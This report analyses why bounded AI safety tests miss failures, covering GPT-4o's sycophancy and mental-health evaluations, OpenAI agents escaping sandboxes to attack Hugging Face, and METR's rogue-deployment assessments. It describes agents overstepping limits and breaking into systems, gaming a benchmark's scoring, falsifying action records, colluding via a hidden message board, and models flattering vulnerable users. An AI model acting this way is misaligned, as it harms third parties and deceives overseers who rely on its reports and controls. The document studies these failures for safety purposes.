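A short test could have exposed the flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes an exchange in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them after one message. Suppose the old model had flattered users in 15 per cent of test conversations and the new one in 30 per cent. About 120 prompts for each version would have given OpenAI an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

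Longer testing would have helped much less, because a longer A/B test would have collected more of the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI thinks probably helped cause the problem. In its first account, OpenAI did say that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy flattery on the first day and tire of it, or come to depend on it, by the third month. A trial lasting months might have detected either change, but only if it had measured something other than whether users liked each answer.

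OpenAI later published a clearer measurement of what an assessment can miss when it lacks a relevant test. In October 2025, it updated GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. It wrote two new tests and ran them on both the updated model and the August version (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025).

| Test | Available in August? | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|---|
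| Self-harm: stated intent | Yes | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | Yes | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Emotional reliance | No | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | No | 27.3% | 92.6% |

*Share of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules*

The August version did much worse on the two new tests than on the two older ones. OpenAI had built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low scores partly reflect that choice and are weak evidence about ordinary use. The older tests were also deliberately difficult, but developers had probably had longer to improve on them. Even so, a model that looked fairly safe on self-harm had a large weakness in a neighbouring area, and finding it did not require a longer test.

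### Safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged a different weakness: parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

Testers cannot find this problem with conversations of three or four messages, however many they run, just as a 15-day test cannot reveal a failure that first appears on day 60. But testing a long conversation can be quick, because a program can feed a model hundreds of earlier messages in a few minutes. Even a firm with Tern's ten days could have looked for the problem if it had thought to.

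*DelusionEval* (2026) tests models on 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Researchers gave each model part of a history and judged its next reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 per cent of the time. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate to 41.1 per cent. A tester who used only the shorter histories would have underestimated the problem but would have been unlikely to miss it.

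A test that checks only the first reply can also miss the problem completely. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) follows hostile conversations for about 100 messages. In one subject area, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, gave safe replies 90 per cent of the time at the first turn and 28 per cent at the deepest. In another, the rate fell from 100 per cent to 38 per cent.

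The decline continued even when the simulated user's messages became milder, which suggests that earlier requests and concessions still influenced the model. The researchers do not claim that this influence was the only cause. Their simulated users were adversaries, and a person in distress may affect a model differently.

Many newer mental health tests are still fairly short. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses conversations of 16 turns. *K-Bench* (2026) discusses an earlier benchmark, VERA-MH, which has 90 simulated conversations of 20 turns each and covers only suicide risk. So a test with more turns can still leave out most mental health risks.

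### Good advice at the wrong time

Some failures are hard to see in any single reply. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes how a chatbot can foster dependence through a long series of comforting messages, none of which is an obvious violation. This kind of multi-step failure can happen without anyone planning it.

A reasonable reply can also be harmful if it comes too late or too early. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested models with increasingly psychotic messages. GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several older Claude models eventually treated the messages as a clinical matter, but only after a long exchange in which the delusion could take hold. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the danger quickly, but told the user to disengage before it had made much attempt to explain what might be happening or to test the belief against reality.

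In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied timing over a much longer period. They built simulated users from the real chat histories of 22 people and ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each. The assistant was Gemma 4, an open model, with memory of earlier sessions. Halfway through every simulation except the control runs, the simulated user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. Some users later brought it up again, and their recovery could go well, stall or waver.

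After a crisis, the assistant's advice matched the user's readiness less well than in comparable periods without a crisis, mainly because the assistant recommended next steps too early. This happened most when recovery had stalled. The assistant rarely gave plainly unproductive advice, but it often left out support that clinicians expected, such as following up or planning what to do next. A test that checks each reply for harmful content would pass most of these conversations because it would not detect missing support.

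Three reviewers judged the simulated messages to be in character 87.9 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 88.0 per cent for messages the real users had written. But sixty sessions is still short compared with the donated histories, which had a median of 364. The study also tested only one assistant, so a commercial chatbot might do better or worse.

### Following people instead of conversations

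Tests that use replayed histories or simulated users cannot measure how a chatbot affects a person. In *DelusionEval*, the user's messages come from a conversation with another model, so the tested model's replies cannot make the user calmer or more distressed. Researchers have to follow real users over time to measure those effects.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. Each person used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the model.

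On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but they also spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after accounting for their starting levels. The voice versions had better results than text at average levels of use, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Because the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, they could not tell whether heavy use caused loneliness or lonely people used the chatbot more.

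Four weeks is longer than outside testers usually get with a new model, but the average participant spent only 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, or about two and a half hours in total. The trial was also too small to study rare crises. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the participants were typical, there was about an even chance that none of them would show such signs in a given week.

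*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a much longer period. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. Only 439 people answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers adjusted statistically for the people who dropped out, but this cannot reveal what happened to them. The study also did not use random assignment.

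The longest-running studies therefore provide the weakest evidence about cause. They also take too long to guide most releases, because the developer has usually replaced the model by the time a one-year study ends.

### Signs of crisis and claims in court

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimates that 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one of these groups.

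ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 500 million in April 2025 to more than 900 million in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Across that range, 0.15 per cent is between 750,000 and 1.35 million people a week. These estimates are uncertain because a detector that catches many cases of something so rare will also produce false alarms. They also measure distress among users, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Many of these people may have been unwell before they used ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them.

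The claim that ChatGPT caused harm is now before the courts. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a California court combined twelve cases in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and gave people information about harming themselves. By December there were 33 cases, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). The litigation is at an early stage. The judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, according to *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026).

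A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families argue that OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety and that this was a product defect. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from stricter product liability rules. OpenAI has also asked people to reserve judgement, saying that initial court filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

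On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims and rushing out models with too little testing, and that they cite sycophancy as evidence that it was trying to make users dependent. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

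One of the private cases concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI's October update. His family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. If a court accepts this, it will be evidence that the new tests and safeguards left a serious gap. The transcripts in these cases may also help show whether the safeguards failed at once, which a short test could have detected, or only after long use.

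### Whether the new tests will catch the next failure

OpenAI can reply that its tests now cover what went wrong. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, it began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests. It also built a set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable on them.

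OpenAI has since begun to deal with risks that span separate chats, where a request may look harmless unless the model knows what the user said earlier. ChatGPT can now keep short, temporary notes about serious warning signs. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, with these notes, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations improved by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, so it is unclear how many failures remain.

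This is progress on known failures, but a test may cover only part of a known failure. OpenAI's October 2025 test of long conversations covered users who ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm. In May 2026, OpenAI also reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. The tests behind those figures focused mainly on whether the model recognises that earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. A model could refuse every dangerous request and still fail to discourage a user from self-harm. *DelusionEval* also tests for this, and in August 2026 models from every developer it covers still showed substantial rates of harmful behaviour.

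OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-5 didn't cover a problem closely related to the GPT-4o failure. In May 2025, the company's account of the GPT-4o update had named mental health and emotional over-reliance as concerns. Three months later, it launched GPT-5 without the two tests that would later expose the model's weaknesses in those areas. OpenAI said at the time that it was working on better benchmarks for emotional distress, so it did not hide the gap.

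OpenAI's procedural changes may help more with unknown failures, because they don't depend on identifying the failure in advance. The company promised to let expert testers' judgement block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to consider an extra trial phase for volunteers. In April 2025, the testers' unease was the only check that pointed towards the problem. OpenAI has not said how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how many false alarms this policy would cause.

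Testers can also learn from real use. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examines 20,000 real conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm risk, and recommends such audits to complement testing before release. Real use reveals some failures sooner than others. Sycophancy showed up in single replies to millions of people, so OpenAI recognised it within a weekend. The company publicly acknowledged the weakness in long conversations 15 months after launching GPT-4o.

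## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

Unlike the GPT-4o update, which did harm after release, OpenAI's agents did harm during a test in July 2026. While the company was measuring how well its models could hack, agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Two long accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, after six days on OpenAI's premises.

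### Notes between isolated agents

The incident began with ordinary tasks that happened to be impossible. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but OpenAI had blocked its access to the internet. The agent spent a long time looking for a way around the block, then tried to break into Artifactory, an internal server that agents in many sandboxes used to fetch software. The attempt failed, but the agent wrote a file to the server in the process.

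On 12 May, another agent lacked a protein database file that its task required. It guessed that an agent in a different sandbox might have the file, and left a note on the server asking for it. By the next day, other agents were finding notes like this and adding their own. OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone but had given them all the same login, so they could read and leave notes without exploiting a security flaw.

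On 26 May, agents used tips from the board to exploit a flaw in the server and reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and saw agents online without permission.

OpenAI started training the research model behind most of the later attack on 11 June, after these sightings, according to a timeline that the blogger Simon Willison compiled from an OpenAI talk. The company wanted the model to be persistent and good at working with other agents, and trained it while the message board and the route to the internet were both open. Some of the training also rewarded misconduct. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where the program was stored, copied it and received a high score.

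### An alert, an outage and a restart

By late June, OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. On 26 June, agents working on these tasks gained administrator rights over the shared server.

A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the run could continue.

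It continued until 4 July, when the agents overloaded the server and it stopped working. Investigators then found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, closed the flaw and withdrew the shared login. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, believing it had fixed the problem.

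Accounts differ on how much OpenAI understood at this point. Fortune (2026) reported in early August that the company had discovered the agents' messages and shut the operation down. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the rebuild erased the board only as a side effect, and that the leaders handling the July response did not know why the board mattered. If so, they did not understand its importance even though staff had known about it since May.

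### The attack

Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, about three hours after the first run that METR later studied. The same day, they found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so these 1,200 were a small minority. METR attributes about 95 per cent of them to the research model and 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol.

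Most of them were stuck. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those tasks may have no solution. Tasks from this group accounted for 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they set out to deceive it. One agent divided the work among hundreds of others. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments from this coordinator, either directly or through other agents. Some agents agreed to wreck their own runs in experiments that could benefit only the other agents.

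The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find information there about how the scoring worked. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private files. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and in under 13 hours the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and collected passwords for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging system.

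Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main organisers, suddenly stopped. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

The agents did not need to do any of this to pass. OpenAI's version of the scoring program checked only the flag, so they could have passed on the first day by submitting the flags they already had.

### The discovery

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It had already reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

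On 19 July, agents set off an alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems. Some were running on a different research model and had found keys that earlier agents had left on the server. OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert, by which time agents had taken control of a research cluster. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

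Hugging Face had therefore cut the agents off a week before OpenAI knew what they had done. OpenAI might have taken even longer to find out if the agents had left its own systems alone.

Booth describes the breach as serious but says its immediate consequences were limited. By the measures of seriousness set out earlier, it was moderately severe and only partly reversible, since Hugging Face could replace its passwords but could not recall the private code and data that the agents had copied.

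### What the test could not show

If Tern had run these tests under an ordinary contract, its report would have given the share of ExploitGym tasks that each model solved. Readers could not have learned of the attack from those figures.

OpenAI scored each run separately. An agent that crashed its own run to gather information for the others would have counted as a failure, as would one that spent three days organising the attack and never submitted a flag. Together, the agents were far more capable than their scores implied, because each could start from what the others had found, much as in the earlier four-step example. Credentials found by one agent, for instance, led to another's break-in.

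Anyone reading a single run's reasoning could also have seen the evidence, however. On finding the board, one agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The volume of text made such reading difficult. Many runs were millions of tokens long, and METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI models read some 1,300 of them. It suspects that those models made errors it did not catch. Checking what agents were writing to the one server they all shared would have been cheaper.

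ExploitGym also measures skill and does not score conduct. Because the scoring program accepted a correct flag from any source, an agent that cheated could have earned the same score as one that did the work. More trials would not have corrected this, so it was a coverage error. METR had to read the agents' reasoning to learn how they had behaved. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. METR searched for agents that considered telling a human and found between three and six, none of which tried.

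Even a record of the agents' actions would not have been fully reliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents falsified entries to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases METR found were small trials of the technique. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program and did not tamper with their written reasoning, so METR could tell what they were doing.

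The test design relied on the assumption that the sandbox would hold. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox, and that agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in the server's software. That does not excuse the assumption, because by 7 July agents had already escaped at least once and taken over the server. The sandboxes also all used the same server, a weakness that inspecting any single sandbox would not have revealed.

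The test would probably have shown even less if the sandboxes had held. The agents could not have reached each other, so they would have had no board to join, and testers would not have seen that they were willing to help strangers attack a company. Good containment is still worth having, but testers who want to know how agents behave as a group need to let them meet in an environment built for that.

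The last limit was which models outsiders tested. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, which only a few of its staff used, so pre-release testing would not have covered it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it either. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. GPT-5.6 Sol, which outsiders did test, played a smaller part. One Sol agent repeated a break-in that another agent had worked out, and others copied private data. Nobody has shown that Sol would have started the attack without the research model.

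Lack of time was not the problem, since some agents ran for days. OpenAI also allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products do, and agents were more likely to find and use the board when allowed more reasoning. A brief test with little reasoning allowed would have been safer for Hugging Face, but it would have revealed less about the models.

### Warnings that people saw

OpenAI had evidence of the problem well before the attack, though none of it came from the test's scores.

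| Date | What people at OpenAI saw or heard | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees warned executives about poor monitoring of models during tests | Executives said the tests had to move quickly |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and agents online without permission | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to agents using the board and moving through the network | The run continued |
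| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server | OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted the tests two days later |
| 8 to 18 July | No alert | The attack went unnoticed |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests |

*Warnings inside OpenAI and the response to them*

The New York Times reported the employees' warning on 29 September, and *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of that report. The newspaper saw the emails, and the employees told it that no new security measures followed. They had warned in general terms that nobody was watching the tests properly, and did not predict that agents would talk to each other.

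The sightings in May and June were much more specific. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) and *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) both treat them as missed chances. By 27 June, staff had traced an alert to a message board and a route through the network, neither of which was part of the test. For that date, it is therefore a weak defence to say that hacking tests naturally set off security alerts and that staff who stopped every run that looked like hacking would never finish a test. OpenAI has not said how many such alerts turn out to be harmless.

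Outsiders can't fully judge that decision because OpenAI has not explained it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) complains that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning from the models or the employees. The on-call staff may not have known about the May sightings, in which case they were judging a single odd event.

OpenAI acted on 5 July, but it treated the episode as a software flaw. It fixed the flaw and restarted the agents that had found it, and within a day they had found another way out. If OpenAI had seen the agents' behaviour as the problem, it would have had a reason to keep the tests off, or at least to watch them closely.

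There was no warning from 8 to 18 July, and the attack went unseen, because OpenAI was not running its misconduct monitoring on these tests. It had programs that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, and used them on much of its training and on most of its internal coding agents. Only this gap in monitoring supports the claim that the limits of an assessment hide serious failures. The events that led up to the attack continued because people who had evidence did not stop the tests, and those decisions, made in May and June, are evidence about OpenAI's management.

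OpenAI has come close to accepting this. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter account, published the same day, says they "should have".

The technical report also describes the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That description does not fit the record well, because although the scale of the attack was new, the behaviour behind it had been recurring for two months. Agents set up message boards in May and again in July, and they reached the internet without permission before and after OpenAI rebuilt the server. OpenAI's later review found that serious unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model. METR adds that other companies' agents have built similar boards.

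### Whether production safeguards would have stopped it

OpenAI's main reply is that the agents ran without the safeguards used in its public products, and that those safeguards would have flagged the agents' behaviour. It turned them off to measure the most the models could do. The company has since tested several of the safeguards on the incident.

One safeguard is a set of filters that block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI found that these would have flagged the agents' responses in ExploitGym. But ExploitGym's tasks require hacking, so the filters would presumably have flagged an honest solution too, and the result is little evidence of whether they can detect an agent that exceeds its instructions. METR did not examine the question but thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. They might have helped less in May, when the tasks involved a spreadsheet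 and a protein file.

Another safeguard is the software and standing instructions that surround a model in OpenAI's products. In a test built after the incident, these reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100 in the best case. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives neither the starting rate nor the number of trials. If each agent had decided independently, a hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Those seven might have given up without a larger group to join. But a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's private files, so even a very low rate may still be too high when a company launches tens of thousands of agents.

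The new test also shows that a bounded assessment can easily measure this tendency once its designers know to look for it. OpenAI wrote the test within weeks, using the same benchmark. Before July, the company had measured how well its models could attack the programs in ExploitGym, but not how often they attacked anything else.

OpenAI also ran a program that reviews agents' riskier actions before they take effect. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked. The monitors that read models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These two results are more persuasive because they concern what the agents did, not just the subject of the test. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so the results don't show how well it would catch something unfamiliar. The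 monitors also had an easy task, since these agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

The reply is reasonable reassurance for customers, who use the models with the safeguards on, but it does much less to excuse the test. Developers have to turn off some safeguards to learn what a model can do, so hacking tests are among the situations where they most need separate protection. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in every training run and test where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

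An alert more than a day before the breach would still have come about two weeks after the 27 June alert, which reached staff but did not stop the run. OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If that rule had applied to the June alert, the run would probably have stopped before the agents overloaded the server, and two weeks before they reached Hugging Face's private files.

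## METR's assessments before and after the attack

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, METR examined how OpenAI and three other companies were using AI agents internally. It limited the assessment to a window from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and one main question. METR published the results in May as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In August, it returned to OpenAI to investigate the attack, within dates that OpenAI set.

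### Four companies in one month

For this study, METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a single model before its release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. A company's most capable model is often one that the public can't use, and assessing the whole company avoids the common mistake of overlooking it.

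METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity, and summarised its answers in its *Progress Report* (2026).

METR tested the agents' capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

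On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

Models' opportunity for harmful behaviour depended on monitoring, which had caught many instances of it but varied in quality. Some of the evidence for this came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses the exercise.

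METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company made stopping it a high priority. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The definition of a rogue deployment leaves out some ways of weakening human control. An approved agent that gives its supervisors slanted advice or deliberately does poor safety research is running with permission, so METR's conclusion doesn't cover that kind of harm.

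### How well it anticipated the summer

The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit METR's definition only loosely. OpenAI's staff had launched them and knew they were running, but did not know what the agents were doing. On a strict reading, METR's forecast was about a different event, but its findings on motive and monitoring still apply, and most of them were largely correct.

The attack began with agents stuck on hard or impossible tasks, where METR had said agents tend to misbehave. In August, METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model tagged 97 as wanting access to the scoring program or information about it, and 66 as interested in shared infrastructure or credentials. Interest in infrastructure or credentials is a little closer to seeking power, although the agents mostly seem to have wanted these in order to pass their tests.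 METR did not have time to check the tags carefully.

In the spring, METR had also judged that monitoring models' reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks. The July agents wrote openly about the attack, and OpenAI's later tests of its reasoning monitors support METR's judgement.

METR's finding that agents could not withstand a determined company also held up, but it was less reassuring than it sounded because it assumed an active investigation. OpenAI began stopping the tests within hours of the alert on 19 July, but nobody had been looking for the previous 11 days, so the agents did not need much stealth during that time.

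METR was less prepared for the scale of the cooperation. It had written of small rogue deployments, but about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used the message board in July. The report did flag the risk of "collusion", according to Secure AI Now's advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

METR deserves little credit for predicting that more capable agents would be harder to control, since most people in the field expected that. Its finding about hard tasks was more specific and useful. From it, a reader at OpenAI could have inferred that a benchmark full of unsolved hacking problems needed close monitoring. But the report's executive summary discusses internal agents in general and does not single out capability tests. The two OpenAI employees who had complained to executives about unmonitored tests raised a more precise concern.

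The assessment also went out of date quickly. METR published it on 19 May, a week after an OpenAI agent left the first note asking another agent for help. OpenAI did not start training the research model behind most of the attack until 11 June, so another month of testing in the spring could not have covered that model.

Repeating the assessment would have been more useful than lengthening it. If METR had repeated it every three months, the second window would have run from mid-May to mid-June, and METR might have learned of the late May sightings by asking. METR designed the process to be repeated, but planned the next round for late 2026.

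Even with these weaknesses, the *Frontier Risk Report* is good evidence against the claim that short, narrow assessments predictably miss the most serious failures. Despite limited time and a narrow question, METR identified the main motive behind the attack and the value of the monitoring that OpenAI failed to use.

### What the four companies could withhold

METR could release the public report without the companies' approval, which was an improvement on some of its earlier agreements. It had needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b, an open model (METR, 2025), and later its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

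But each company could leave the project without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn. The four that stayed could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says the companies removed some interesting supporting detail that was less relevant.

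METR acknowledges that the need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It offered the silent exit partly to maintain those relations, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The last choice made the warning less useful to outsiders. Readers of the public version could learn that monitoring quality varied, but the report was not meant to show them which company was worst. METR also wrote a private report for each company, so OpenAI may have received more specific criticism than the public did.

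### What OpenAI put in and out of scope

The August investigation began much more abruptly. METR and OpenAI agreed its terms on 29 July, and METR's team arrived that evening for a planned two days. OpenAI set the investigation to cover 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the shared server that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then.

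The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour.

Several larger questions were out of scope:

- how the behaviour arose during training, including the incidents that began in May
- whether the attack was part of a broader pattern
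- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were adequate.

The dates suit a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but they exclude some of the most worrying events. By 13 July, the last day in scope, agents had again obtained administrator credentials for the shared server. METR could not say whether the agents used them. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who spent three days reading the METR and OpenAI reports, says the later takeover of part of OpenAI seems even more concerning than the attack METR studied. Platformer, a technology newsletter, complains that OpenAI's discussion of that takeover is minimal.

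The cut-off also weakened METR's findings about the days it did study. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to edit or delete old messages fairly easily. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents materially altered the record, but cannot rule it out. It also cannot rule out that agents rewrote their own transcripts after 13 July. METR would have needed records from the excluded days to settle either point.

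Later evidence suggests that the question about a broader pattern deserved an answer. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found agents leaving links for one another on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. The agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages, some about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. These tasks had nothing to do with hacking, so ExploitGym's peculiarities can't fully explain the behaviour. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the benchmark's role but had left training out of scope.

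### What the return visits added

OpenAI invited the team back twice, bringing the total to six days on site. METR recorded what it had to work with and what it learned at each stage, so the investigation provides unusually direct evidence of what assessors can find with more time.

| Visit | Main evidence | What METR could do or learn |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts and the full message board, much of it received during the visit | Wrote a report without confident conclusions |
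| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and messages, with faster computing | Decoded shared files, estimated when agents acted, and found that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Reconstructed the agents' joint projects and discovered that some had falsified their records |

*METR's three visits to OpenAI*

On the first visit, METR started with part of the message board and about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. It asked for more and received another 200 or so transcripts. The complete set of 1.2 million board entries arrived late on the final day. If the investigation had ended as planned, METR would have had almost no time to study the full board, which was the agents' main means of communication.

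The second visit mainly gave METR more time with the same transcripts, along with a higher limit on how much text its AI models could process. METR used the visit to test how complete its evidence was. It drew 100 random messages from the board, identified 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and tried to find the agents that had written them. It succeeded for only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

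The transcripts covered so little because OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in. That method could easily miss an agent that had organised others or developed ways to cheat. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym agent that appeared to have used the main board during the incident. METR repeated its test with another 100 messages, found the exact action behind 93 of them, and identified a probable author for six more.

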